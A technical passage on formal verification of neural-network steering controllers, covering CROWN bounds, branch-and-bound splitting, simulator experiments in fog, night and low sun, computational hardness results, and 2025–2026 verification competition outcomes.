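In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines until only the inputs remain. To find an upper bound on the angle, it uses a neuron's upper line if that neuron's output raises the angle and its lower line if the output reduces the angle. The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN must first do the same calculation for every earlier layer. It ends with one linear formula above the true angle and another below it. If every input may change by up to ε, the highest value of the upper formula is its value at the original image plus ε times the sum of its coefficients' absolute values, so no search is necessary.

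The slope of the lower line affects how tight the bounds are. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. In the haze example that slope is 2/3, and the lower bound becomes exactly −0.67, which is better than CROWN's. On larger networks, CROWN's rule usually gives tighter bounds. For two classifiers with more than 3,000 neurons each, Zhang and colleagues certified distances 19% to 26% larger with CROWN than with Fast-Lin. A later refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes for each problem and would find the 2/3 slope in the haze example.

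CROWN also uses lines to bound smooth functions, including the inverse tangent at the end of SDLV's steering network. A verifier doesn't need the lines there because the inverse tangent always increases, so applying it to both ends of its input interval gives the output interval.

### Splitting the region

CROWN's interval for the haze network still extends to −1, beyond the tolerance of 0.84 degrees. Cutting the region into pieces can help, because the lines fit the ReLU curve more closely when l and u are closer together. The worst bound over all the pieces then holds for the whole region.

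| Haze strength | CROWN's interval | Within 0.84°? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −1° to 0° | no |
| 0 to 0.5 | −1° to 0° | no |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5° to 0° | yes |
| 0 to 0.25 | −0.5° to 0° | yes |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.75° to −0.5° | yes |

Halving the region once proves only the upper half safe. Halving the lower half proves the rest, so three pieces are enough to prove that the angle never changes by more than 0.75 degrees. Interval arithmetic can also prove the network safe, but it needs seven pieces.

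With several inputs, the verifier must choose which one to split. In the drone example, halving the range of the approach angle lowers the highest bound from 22 to 20, which is just enough, while halving the range of the distance lowers it only to 21. ReluVal uses gradients to pick the input that most influences the output. Wang and colleagues prove that if the network is Lipschitz continuous, repeated splitting brings the interval as close as desired to the true range in a finite number of steps.

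A verifier can also split on neurons instead of inputs. It considers the case where a ReLU is on and the case where it is off, and in each case the neuron is exactly linear. For the haze network, the two cases are

- on: f(s) = s − 1, with 3s − 1 ≥ 0;
- off: f(s) = −2s, with 3s − 1 ≤ 0.

The verifier has to use the condition as well as the formula. If it lets s range from 0 to 1 in both cases, the bounds are −1 and −2, no better than before. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how current tools include the condition by adding a multiple of it to the bound, with a multiplier β that must not be negative. When the neuron is on, 3s − 1 is at least zero, so

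f(s) ≥ (s − 1) − β(3s − 1).

With β = 1/3, the right-hand side is −2/3 for every s, which is the exact minimum. When the neuron is off, β = 2/3 gives the same result. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice makes the bound looser but still sound.

Whether it is better to split on inputs or ReLUs depends on the number of inputs. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) calls input splitting inefficient for high-dimensional inputs, and reports that earlier work found splitting on ReLUs far more efficient. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) argues for splitting the inputs when there are few of them, because a narrower input range tightens the bounds in every layer, while splitting on a neuron may not tighten the bounds in the layers before it.

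### Opposite errors, and how verifiers combine the methods

An incomplete search such as DLV's can wrongly verify an unsafe network as safe. Bound propagation never does, apart from rounding errors, but it can fail to verify a safe network, as CROWN did with the haze network before the split. An interval that exceeds the tolerance may therefore mean that the network is unsafe or only that the bounds are loose.

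A method called branch and bound uses each kind of evidence for what it can prove. For each piece of the region, the verifier

1. computes bounds on the output, and marks the piece as safe if they fit within the tolerance;
2. runs the network on one or more points in the piece, and stops with a counterexample if an output exceeds the tolerance;
3. otherwise splits the piece and repeats the process on each part.

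If the tolerance for the haze network were 0.6 degrees, no amount of splitting could prove it safe. But running the network at s = 0.375, the middle of the last piece in the table, gives −0.625 degrees, which is a counterexample.

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) notes that interval arithmetic and CROWN are incomplete on their own, but that even interval arithmetic becomes complete when combined with repeated halving of the inputs. But the tree of cases created by splitting grows exponentially, according to *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), so verifiers recompute the bounds after each split to rule out as many branches as possible.

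This suggests that a search like DLV's would be better used to look for counterexamples inside a branch-and-bound verifier. The verifier would prove safety from the bounds, so a failed search would only waste time.

Most of these tools are designed for classifiers, but a steering tolerance can be expressed in the same format. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* assumes the user has added the property to the network as final layers. The own-output test can be added as one layer of two neurons, which compute t − (f(y) − f(x)) and t + (f(y) − f(x)), where f(x) is a known constant. The network is safe if neither can become negative.

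### Bounds on steering in fog, at night and in low sun

Ghalan and colleagues applied CROWN to steering networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their simulated car had one forward-facing camera and drove at 20 miles per hour on a highway and on an arterial road with tighter corners. The network controlled only the steering.

They trained two networks for each road, one on clear conditions only and the other on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. Each network had three convolutional and two fully connected layers. The highway networks had 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU neurons, and the arterial ones had 50,944 and 101,888. To make networks this small drive well, they first trained a larger one with roughly NVIDIA's design, then trained the small ones to imitate it. They also found that a deeper network with the same number of neurons had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times wider, which makes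 verification harder.

For each place p along the road, they rendered a clear image and a second image from the same camera position in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), for s from 0 to 1.

The region has only one dimension, however many pixels change, so the researchers divided it into 16 sub-intervals at each place and ran plain CROWN on each sub-interval. Splitting tightened the bounds more than optimizing the linear relaxations did. With only four sub-intervals, one case exceeded the tolerance by 7%, while α-CROWN, which optimizes the relaxations, took far longer and improved the bounds very little.

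A network passes if its average steering deviation along the road stays within the tolerance derived earlier from the car's motion. The haze may have a different strength at each place, so the largest possible average deviation is the average of the largest deviations at the individual places. For the 133 places on the arterial road, 133 × 16 = 2,128 small calculations cover every combination of strengths and take a few minutes on one graphics processor. Testing ten strengths at each place in every combination would take 10^133 runs.

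They also had each network drive three laps in every condition at full strength. The table gives the car's largest distance from the centre of its lane. The car leaves its lane when this distance exceeds 0.67 metres.

| Road | Trained on | Condition | Driving | Largest distance | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | clear only | fog | stayed in lane | 0.40 m | certified |
| Highway | clear only | night | left lane | – | refused |
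| Highway | clear only | low sun | left lane | – | refused |
| Highway | all four | fog | stayed in lane | 0.11 m | certified |
| Highway | all four | night | stayed in lane | 0.26 m | certified |
| Highway | all four | low sun | stayed in lane | 0.16 m | certified |
| Arterial | clear only | fog | left lane | – | refused |
| Arterial | clear only | night | left lane | – | refused |
| Arterial | clear only | low sun | left lane | – | refused |
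| Arterial | all four | fog | stayed in lane | 0.59 m | refused |
| Arterial | all four | night | stayed in lane | 0.30 m | refused |
| Arterial | all four | low sun | stayed in lane | 0.67 m | certified |

All six highway verdicts match how the networks drove, as do four of the six on the arterial road. In the other two, the verifier did not certify a network that drove safely. It never certified a network that left its lane. The four cases in clear conditions also have certificates, but these are trivial because the clear image's deviation from itself is zero.

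Ghalan and colleagues found actual sets of strengths, one for each place, that push the average to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. Loose bounds therefore don't explain the two failures to certify, because no sound verifier could have certified these networks for the region they chose. That region is unrealistic, because it lets the scene switch between full daylight and full night every 14 metres.

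Requiring the same strength along the whole road would fix this without new runs of CROWN. One could average the bounds for each sub-interval over all the places and then take the worst of the 16 averages, instead of taking the worst sub-interval at each place. The two refused networks might well pass, since Ghalan and colleagues found no single strength that takes either beyond the tolerance.

But this change could also undo a correct verdict. The car driven by the clear-trained highway network left its lane in low sun, yet they again found no single strength that exceeds the tolerance, only a mixture of strengths that does.

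Fog on the arterial road raises the same problem. At full strength, the clear-trained network's average deviation was 0.69 times the tolerance, so checking only the rendered fog would have certified the network. But at a strength of 0.41, the deviation was 1.01 times the tolerance. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at a strength of 0.60. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay between the test cases and that these intermediate strengths explain why the car left its lane.

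The intermediate strengths are a good reason to check more than the end point, but they cannot explain those crashes, because the car drove in fog and low sun at full strength. In three of the five cases in which the car left its lane, its average deviation was acceptable in the condition it drove in, and the verifier rejected them because of strengths the car never encountered.

More likely, averaging over the whole lap hid large errors in the corners, since about three-quarters of the arterial road is straight. If so, the method's record depends partly on luck, and a network could fail in one corner while staying within tolerance at every strength.

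The certificate for low sun on the arterial road has a different weakness. It limits how far low sun can shift the steering from the network's output in clear conditions, but the network already strayed 0.40 metres from the centre in clear conditions. The verifier certified the network for low sun, where it came within a centimetre of using up its whole margin, but refused to certify it for night, where it stayed within 0.30 metres of the centre.

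The figure of 1.01 is also too close to the limit to be strong evidence. The tolerance depends on the 1.85 seconds that Ghalan and colleagues fitted to the highway, and using 1.83 seconds instead would bring the fog result within tolerance. They did not report how much the arterial verdicts depend on the fitted value.

The researchers tried to find out why the arterial road was harder, and ruled out the size of the network and the resolution of the image. They also trained 16 new versions of the network, and none passed a stricter driving test. Even the large network that the small ones imitated used at least 70% of its margin in fog. They attribute the difference to the road itself, so a result for one road may not carry over to another. All of this evidence comes from a simulator, and nobody has yet driven the networks at the intermediate strengths where the bounds predict failure.

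### Verification that starts at a hidden layer

Cheng and colleagues avoided images when they verified Audi's waypoint network. They wanted to show that the network never points far left when the road bends right, but nobody can write "the road bends right" as a formula about pixels. Allowing every possible image doesn't work either, because the verifier then always finds counterexamples that no camera would record on a road, such as images without texture.

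They therefore started at a layer near the end of the network, as DLV can when it starts in a hidden layer, and verified only the layers after it. To define the region, they took the lowest and highest value of each neuron in that layer over the training data, which they had recorded on a stretch of the German A9 motorway. A second, smaller network took the same neurons as input and classified whether the road bent right. An exact solver then searched the recorded ranges for neuron values at which the small network detected a right bend but the main network pointed far left, and found none.

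The proof covers only images whose neuron values fall within the recorded ranges, so a monitor has to check each image while the car drives. It raises a warning if any value falls outside its range. If an image passes, the proof applies to the rest of the calculation. Cheng and colleagues thus replace DLV's covering condition with this check, which takes only a few comparisons per neuron.

They sometimes also recorded the difference between neighbouring neurons, because separate ranges for each neuron can be too loose. In the haze network, suppose the training data contain haze of strength 0, 0.5 and 1. The two neurons output (0, 0), (0.5, 1) and (2, 2). Each ranges from 0 to 2, which allows steering angles from −2 to 2 degrees. But the steering angle is the difference between the two neurons, which only ranges from −0.5 to 0. Adding that limit makes the proof easy. If the car later meets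 haze of strength 1/3, the difference is −0.67. This is outside the range recorded from the training data, so the monitor raises a warning even though the steering is safe.

The value of such a guarantee depends on how often the monitor raises a warning and what the car does next, neither of which Cheng and colleagues report. Audi's network is a backup for a conventional system, so the car could respond to a warning by not relying on the network. A car with only one steering network would need another way to stop safely.

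The small network is another weak point, because the proof skips any right bend that this network fails to recognise. If a share γ of all images show a right bend that it misses, Cheng and colleagues reduce their claim to a probability of 1 − γ. The method also did not work for some properties. When they tried to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes from the same neurons, the result was hardly better than chance. A network that only has to find the next waypoint probably discards that information before its last layers.

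### Choosing a realistic region

A proof's usefulness depends on the region it covers. The most common region is a pixel box, in which every pixel may change independently by up to ε. It is easy to define, and a proof covers every image inside it. But as Ghalan and colleagues point out, a box large enough to include the same road at night also includes images that no camera could form.

Current methods can give bounds too loose to be useful, even for tiny boxes. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a network to find the centre of a Lego road in images from a small robot's camera. The network outputs a position in a 112×112-pixel image. For one image and ε = 0.001, the verification tool NNV bounded the horizontal position between 9 and 107. For ε = 0.01, the bounds were 1 and 112, the full width of the image.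 Training the network to satisfy a robustness condition barely changed the bounds. The researchers also tried other verifiers, but one returned "unknown" and three stopped with errors.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one 8-bit step. The box therefore contains no 8-bit image except the original, yet the bounds allow almost any output. Bukhari and colleagues interpret the wide bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but the bounds could equally be wide because they are loose. An attack on the same box would help distinguish these explanations.

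Blended renders avoid this by varying only one number. Both ends of the blend are images the simulator produces, so the region stays close to the condition of interest. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a fog formula that matched the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted to it much more strongly than to rendered fog. They also considered real photographs, but the clear and foggy pictures in their dataset came from separate drives and differed in more than the weather. Rain was unsuitable because the simulator draws it partly at random.

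Images in the middle of the blend are less realistic than those at its ends. In uniform fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. Suppose full-strength fog leaves 80% of the contrast of a nearby lane marking and 10% of that of a distant one. A blend at strength 0.41 leaves 92% for the nearby marking and 63% for the distant one, but a real, thinner fog that left 92% for the nearby marking would leave only about 41% for the distant one. The blend shows the distant road too clearly, so the failure found at 0.41 may not occur in any real fog. The simulated car switches on its headlights at night, so a half-strength blend of day and night mixes a daylit road with one lit by headlights.

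An image generator can cover a greater variety of scenes. Parameshwaran and Wang trained a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an 80×64-pixel road image into eight numbers and a decoder network rebuilds an image from them. They collected the eight-number codes of many images that call for the same kind of steering, such as a right turn, and took the smallest convex shape around these codes as the region. They then attached the decoder to the steering network, so that the combined network computes a steering command from eight numbers. They checked the combined network over this region with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines CROWN's bounds with splitting on neurons.

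Checking the direction of a turn took 0.37 to 0.62 seconds for images of varying brightness, and 3.2 to 5.0 seconds when each of the 5,120 pixels had separate limits. The region also contains road scenes rather than noise, at least where the decoder works well.

However, the proof covers only images that the decoder can produce. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the network steers almost the same on a rebuilt image as on the original, and they aim for a difference of about 1%. They can measure this difference on the images they have, but it may be larger on new ones. If the decoder leaves out a small obstacle or a faint lane marking, the proof doesn't cover any image that contains it.

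Their choice of images may also make the test too easy. They write that the steering labels come from the simulator's autopilot, but their formula for the region selects images by the steering network's own output. If their program follows the formula, it builds the region for right turns from images on which the network already steers right and leaves out the right turns the network gets wrong.

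A run-time monitor like the one for Audi's network could replace the assumption about rebuilt images. For each camera image, the car would compute the eight-number code, check that it lies in the verified region, and compare the steering commands for the original and rebuilt images. If the commands differed by no more than a set amount, the proven limits, widened by that amount, would also apply to the original image. On every frame, the car would have to run the encoder, the decoder and a second steering calculation.

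## How cost grows with inputs, layers and precision

The time a grid search takes depends mainly on how many numbers can vary. If each of d numbers can take v values, the full grid has v^d points. In DLV's digit experiments, 150 neurons with three values each give about 4 × 10^71 points. Checking them all at a million points per second would take about 10^58 years.

### Counting the points

DLV searched small groups of neurons separately instead. The number of points then depends on the size of the groups:

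| Groups | Values per neuron | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 group of 150 | 3 | 4 × 10^71 |
| 3 groups of 50 | 3 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 15 groups of 10 | 3 | 885,735 |
| 30 groups of 5 | 3 | 7,290 |
| 1 group of 150 | 11 | 2 × 10^156 |
| 30 groups of 5 | 11 | 4,831,530 |

Nearly all of the reduction in search points depends on the assumption that the groups are independent. If neurons interacted in groups of ten instead of five, the search would need 121 times as many points. If they interacted in groups of 50, the search would again be infeasible.

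Searching the groups in pairs would partly check this assumption, and is feasible for a small network. The 30 groups of five form 435 pairs, which gives about 26 million points to test at three values per neuron. This search would find any counterexample on the grid that needs changes in only two groups, but it could miss one that needs changes in three.

The number of values per neuron depends on the precision that a proof requires. Suppose each of d inputs varies over a range of width W, and let m be the margin, the part of the tolerance that remains after subtracting the largest deviation on the grid. With a Lipschitz constant K for L-infinity distance, the grid spacing can be at most 2m/K. The full grid therefore needs about

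(K·W / (2m) + 1)^d

points. In the earlier example with brightness and contrast, W was 0.2 and K was 15. A margin of 0.15 degrees gives 11² = 121 points.

With two disturbances, halving the margin raises the number of points to 21² = 441, which is still easy to check. With ten, it multiplies the number of points by about 640, from 26 billion to 17 trillion. Doubling K has the same effect as halving the margin, so adding layers also increases the number of points if it raises K.

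### Hidden layers can be wider than the image

Searching a hidden layer instead of the input can enlarge the search space. The digit classifier takes 784 pixel values but has 21,632 neurons in its first layer. VGG16, the ImageNet classifier in the DLV experiments, takes 150,528 values and has 3,211,264 neurons in its second layer, where DLV searched. Convolutional layers cause this growth. The digit classifier's first-layer count matches 32 kernels with 26 × 26 positions each.

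If every neuron could take three values, the full grid for the digit classifier would grow from about 10^374 points in the input layer to about 10^10,321 in the first hidden layer. DLV avoids this growth by limiting how many neurons it selects, so in a wider layer the search takes no longer but covers a smaller share of the neurons. Selecting 150 covers 19% of the pixels in a digit, but only 0.7% of the neurons in the first hidden layer.

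Later layers are often narrower. The network that Bukhari and colleagues trained to find the centre of a Lego road takes 12,544 pixel values as input. Each convolutional layer has one kernel, so the number of values never grows. Pooling reduces it to 784, and the fully connected layers then have 256, 128 and 2 neurons. But even for the layer with 128 neurons, a full grid with three values per neuron would have about 10^61 points.

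### What the solver adds

Running the network on one image takes little time. NVIDIA's system processed 30 images per second in the car in 2016, and at that rate 7,290 points would take about four minutes.

In a hidden-layer search, the Z3 solver also has to find an image that corresponds to each point, which takes at least one more calculation. This is fairly easy for a ReLU layer but harder for max-pooling, where any value in a block could be the largest. To limit the work, Huang and colleagues replace only the largest value in the block and reuse the others. The deeper the layer, the more layers the solver has to work back through.

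Checking refinement between layers requires a harder type of formula than finding an image. Finding an image takes only one set of values that works, but refinement must hold for every activation and manipulation in the earlier region. The number of manipulations also grows quickly, from 242 for five neurons to 59,048 for ten, and DLV has to repeat the check whenever it adjusts its steps.

Huang and colleagues report only total times, not how long each part took. But a small digit classifier can process 7,290 images in seconds, so the solver probably took most of the one to two minutes that DLV spent on each digit in the comparison with FGSM and JSMA.

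### DLV's running times

Huang and colleagues ran all their experiments on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. These are their results for single-path search:

| Images | Parameters in the network | Neurons selected | Time to find a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 600,810 | up to 150 of 21,632 | up to several minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 1,250,858 | up to 500 | seconds to 20 minutes |
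| ImageNet (VGG16) | 138,357,544 | up to 20,000 of 3,211,264 | not given |

Search times varied greatly between images. In a multi-path search on German traffic signs, DLV took about 20 minutes to find a change that made the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit of 30. It took only seconds to find one that made the network classify a speed limit of 80 as 30, with 99% confidence. SDLV took 5 to 25 minutes per steering image, which is in a similar range.

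DLV can run on VGG16, the network with 138 million parameters in the last row of the table, because a larger network mainly makes each evaluation slower. This doesn't mean that DLV searched much of the region. Splitting 20,000 neurons into groups of five gives 972,000 points, while the full grid over the same neurons has about 10^9,542.

This matters much less when the search succeeds, because a counterexample is a real failure of the network however little of the region DLV has searched. For one street sign, DLV found a counterexample after changing 6,346 neurons, and VGG16, a large network, classified the altered image as a bird house.

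### What the hardness results rule out

Better search methods can reduce the computation needed for many networks, but probably not for all. Sälzer and Lange study the reachability problem, which is to decide whether any input within given linear limits makes a network produce an output within given linear limits. Searching for a steering counterexample means solving this problem twice, once for angles too far to the left and once for angles too far to the right.

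For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. If one exists, there is a short proof that a computer can check quickly, but a fast method that always finds the answer would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The proof can be a list of which neurons are on and which are off. Fixing these states makes the network linear, so a linear program can quickly find a counterexample. With n neurons that can switch, there are up to 2^n such lists. A guessed input can't always serve as the short proof because, as Sälzer and Lange point out, a real number may need unlimited space to write down.

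Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is still NP-hard for networks with just one layer and simple limits on the inputs and outputs. An expanded version of their paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that it remains NP-hard when ReLU is the only activation function. It also extends the proof of membership in NP, which means that short proofs exist, to all piecewise linear activation functions. SDLV's network ends with an inverse tangent, which isn't piecewise linear, but a verifier can convert the limits on the angle into limits on the inverse tangent's input.

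Having only one output doesn't make verification easy either. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Even a method that always estimates the largest swerve to within a factor of a million would have to distinguish a network that never swerves from one that swerves slightly on a small set of inputs. Allowing a fixed error in degrees wouldn't make the problem easier, because multiplying the output weights by a large number turns a slight swerve into a large one.

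The same paper shows that even approximating a Lipschitz constant K is NP-hard for networks with three or more layers. Part of the difficulty of a search based on K is therefore finding K.

The paper also covers networks with few inputs, which matter for steering in haze or low sun. For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, a verifier can check all the linear pieces in roughly n^d steps. Ideally, a method would take something like 2^d × n steps, so that each added input only doubled the work. With 1,000 neurons and ten inputs, that would reduce 10^30 steps to about a million.

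The paper proves that, for networks with ℓ ≥ 2 layers, deciding whether the output is ever positive is W[ℓ−1]-hard in the number of inputs, d. Under standard assumptions, no method can therefore keep the power of n fixed as d grows. The level of hardness, ℓ − 1, also rises with depth.

The problems remain NP-hard even with a constant number of inputs if the network can be arbitrarily deep. Each layer can fold its input range, doubling the number of straight pieces, so twenty folds turn one line into about a million pieces.

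These results all concern the worst case and rely on networks designed to be hard to verify. A trained steering network may be much easier. Verification can still be slow, so a verifier needs a time limit, and its performance on real networks has to be measured by experiment.

### What verifiers can solve in 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers on the same problems with fixed time limits and cloud computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported on eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

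The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second. It solved 3,108 problems without a wrong answer. The best tools combine branch and bound with linear bounds computed on a graphics processor.

Progress is clearest on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. When researchers first tried to verify its properties, some checks took days and others did not finish. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

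Several problem sets have continuous outputs. These are α,β-CROWN's results:

| Problem set | Output | Inputs | Parameters | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | command for a taxiing aircraft | 4 | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| cGAN | estimated distance to the vehicle ahead | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 20 of 21 |
| TLL Verify Bench | number from a synthetic network | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 of 32 |
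| Collins RUL | remaining life of an aircraft part | 400 to 800 | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| ml4acopf | violation of a power grid's limits | 22 to 402 | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| NN4Sys | estimates for databases and video streaming | 1 to 308 | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 of 194 |

LinearizeNN is the closest to a steering test. It combines an image generator with the aircraft's controller, so its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. The verifier checks that the command stays within a band around a linear formula in these inputs, so the allowed range shifts as the aircraft moves.

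NVIDIA's 2016 network has 250,000 parameters, well within the table's range. But if every pixel may change, the number of inputs exceeds that range. SDLV's images have 97,200 values, while no set in the table has more than 800 inputs. The figure of 800 itself overstates the difficulty, because the robustness problems in Collins RUL change only 2 to 16 of the inputs.

Classifiers that take full images as input give some idea of what verifiers can do with more inputs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, a network that DLV had searched in part. The properties allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. Each proof covers a whole region, which DLV's results for this network never did, but the competition report doesn't give the size of the pixel changes.

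The size of the input region can matter more than the size of the network. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 problems in Metaroom, a set of problems about a moving camera, but the camera movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. For traffic signs, Ladner and colleagues report 45 problems with larger pixel changes, on networks whose weights are mostly −1 or 1. The winning tool found counterexamples in 36, and no tool proved any of the 45 safe.

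Current driving networks can be much larger than NVIDIA's 2016 design, with billions of parameters and input images from several cameras. Many are transformers, which compute how strongly each part of the input should influence every other part. The vision transformers in the competition have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier. With pixel changes of 1/255, α,β-CROWN solved 123 of 200 problems.

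Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 problems as safe. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the designers had removed problems with known counterexamples and warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets, so its perfect score here needs independent confirmation. The organisers can currently check only counterexamples, by running the network on them. They hope eventually to require a checkable proof for each "safe" result.

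The competition's success rates do not predict how often a verifier would succeed on a new steering network, because the people who propose the problems choose the regions and time limits, and some remove the easy cases. The results are encouraging for a network of NVIDIA's size with a few disturbances, but they are no evidence that verification is feasible for a driving transformer with billions of parameters.

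### Ways to reduce the cost

The most effective way to limit the computation is to let only a few numbers vary. Ghalan and colleagues needed only 2,128 calculations for a whole road because they varied one disturbance, in 16 sub-intervals at each place. A second disturbance with 16 sub-intervals would raise the number to 34,048, and a third to 544,768. These numbers are still manageable, but the proof covers only the disturbances that someone thought to include, so a proof for fog doesn't cover a raindrop on the lens.

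A smaller network also takes less computation to verify. Bukhari and colleagues halved the width and height of their images and removed the colour, which reduced each image from 150,528 values to 12,544. Ghalan and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. However, a small network may drive less well, and a proof about it does not apply to the larger network it imitates.

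The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size, as one problem set in the competition shows. The set includes both original networks and versions rewritten by a program called ReluSplitter. A rewritten network computes the same function as the original, but more of its neurons can switch on or off within the region, which makes the property harder to prove. The two leading tools solved all 120 problems in the set, while PyRAT, third overall, solved 94.

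Certified training can make a network easier to verify. During training, the program computes bounds on the network's outputs and adds a penalty when the bounds are too loose. For steering, the penalty could be the width of the interval of possible angles.

Networks designed to withstand small input changes tend to be less accurate, and verifying them can still be slow. Ladner and colleagues tested two such networks, which classify small colour photographs and were designed to withstand pixel changes of up to 2/255. The narrower one classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% would stay correctly classified under any such change. The wider one was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the proven share fell to 60.3%. The verifier also ran out of time on 14.3% of the wider network's images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. Across 60,000 problems on six such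 networks, 2,994 reached the 1,000-second limit, using about 35 days of computing time in total.

Bukhari and colleagues added a robustness condition to training, but it barely changed NNV's bounds. The condition relied on the worst altered images that an attack could find, not on proven bounds. The network satisfied the condition much more often on such images, so training against an attack can make a network more robust without making it easier to verify.

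The alternative that needs the least computation is a statistical guarantee. If a share p of the images in a region is unsafe, the chance that n random images are all safe is (1 − p)^n. So if 3,000 random images are all safe, we can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the region is unsafe. The calculation doesn't involve the number of inputs or layers, or a Lipschitz constant.

A related method, conformal inference, gives a limit in degrees. A tester measures the steering deviation on 999 random images and takes the largest as the limit. The chance that the next image from the same source has a larger deviation is at most one in 1,000, because each of the 1,000 images is equally likely to have the largest. Two tools in the competition, NNV and its successor n2v, offer conformal inference for networks too large for their exact methods.

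The drawback is that a counterexample may still exist. If one image in a million were unsafe, a network processing 30 images per second would receive an unsafe one about every nine hours. Random sampling can also miss a large error that occurs only when many inputs change together. For example, if a swerve occurs only when each of 150 neurons is in the upper half of its range, the region that causes it fills 2^−150 of the box, or less than 10^−45. No feasible number of random samples would find it, although a search that follows gradients might.

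SobolBox's results in the competition are a small test of this risk. The tool evaluates well-spread points, then searches near the extreme outputs, and sometimes reports a property as safe without a proof. It correctly answered all 60 of the four-input aircraft problems in LinearizeNN, but got two of the 21 five-input cGAN problems wrong, apparently because it reported "safe" where other tools found counterexamples.
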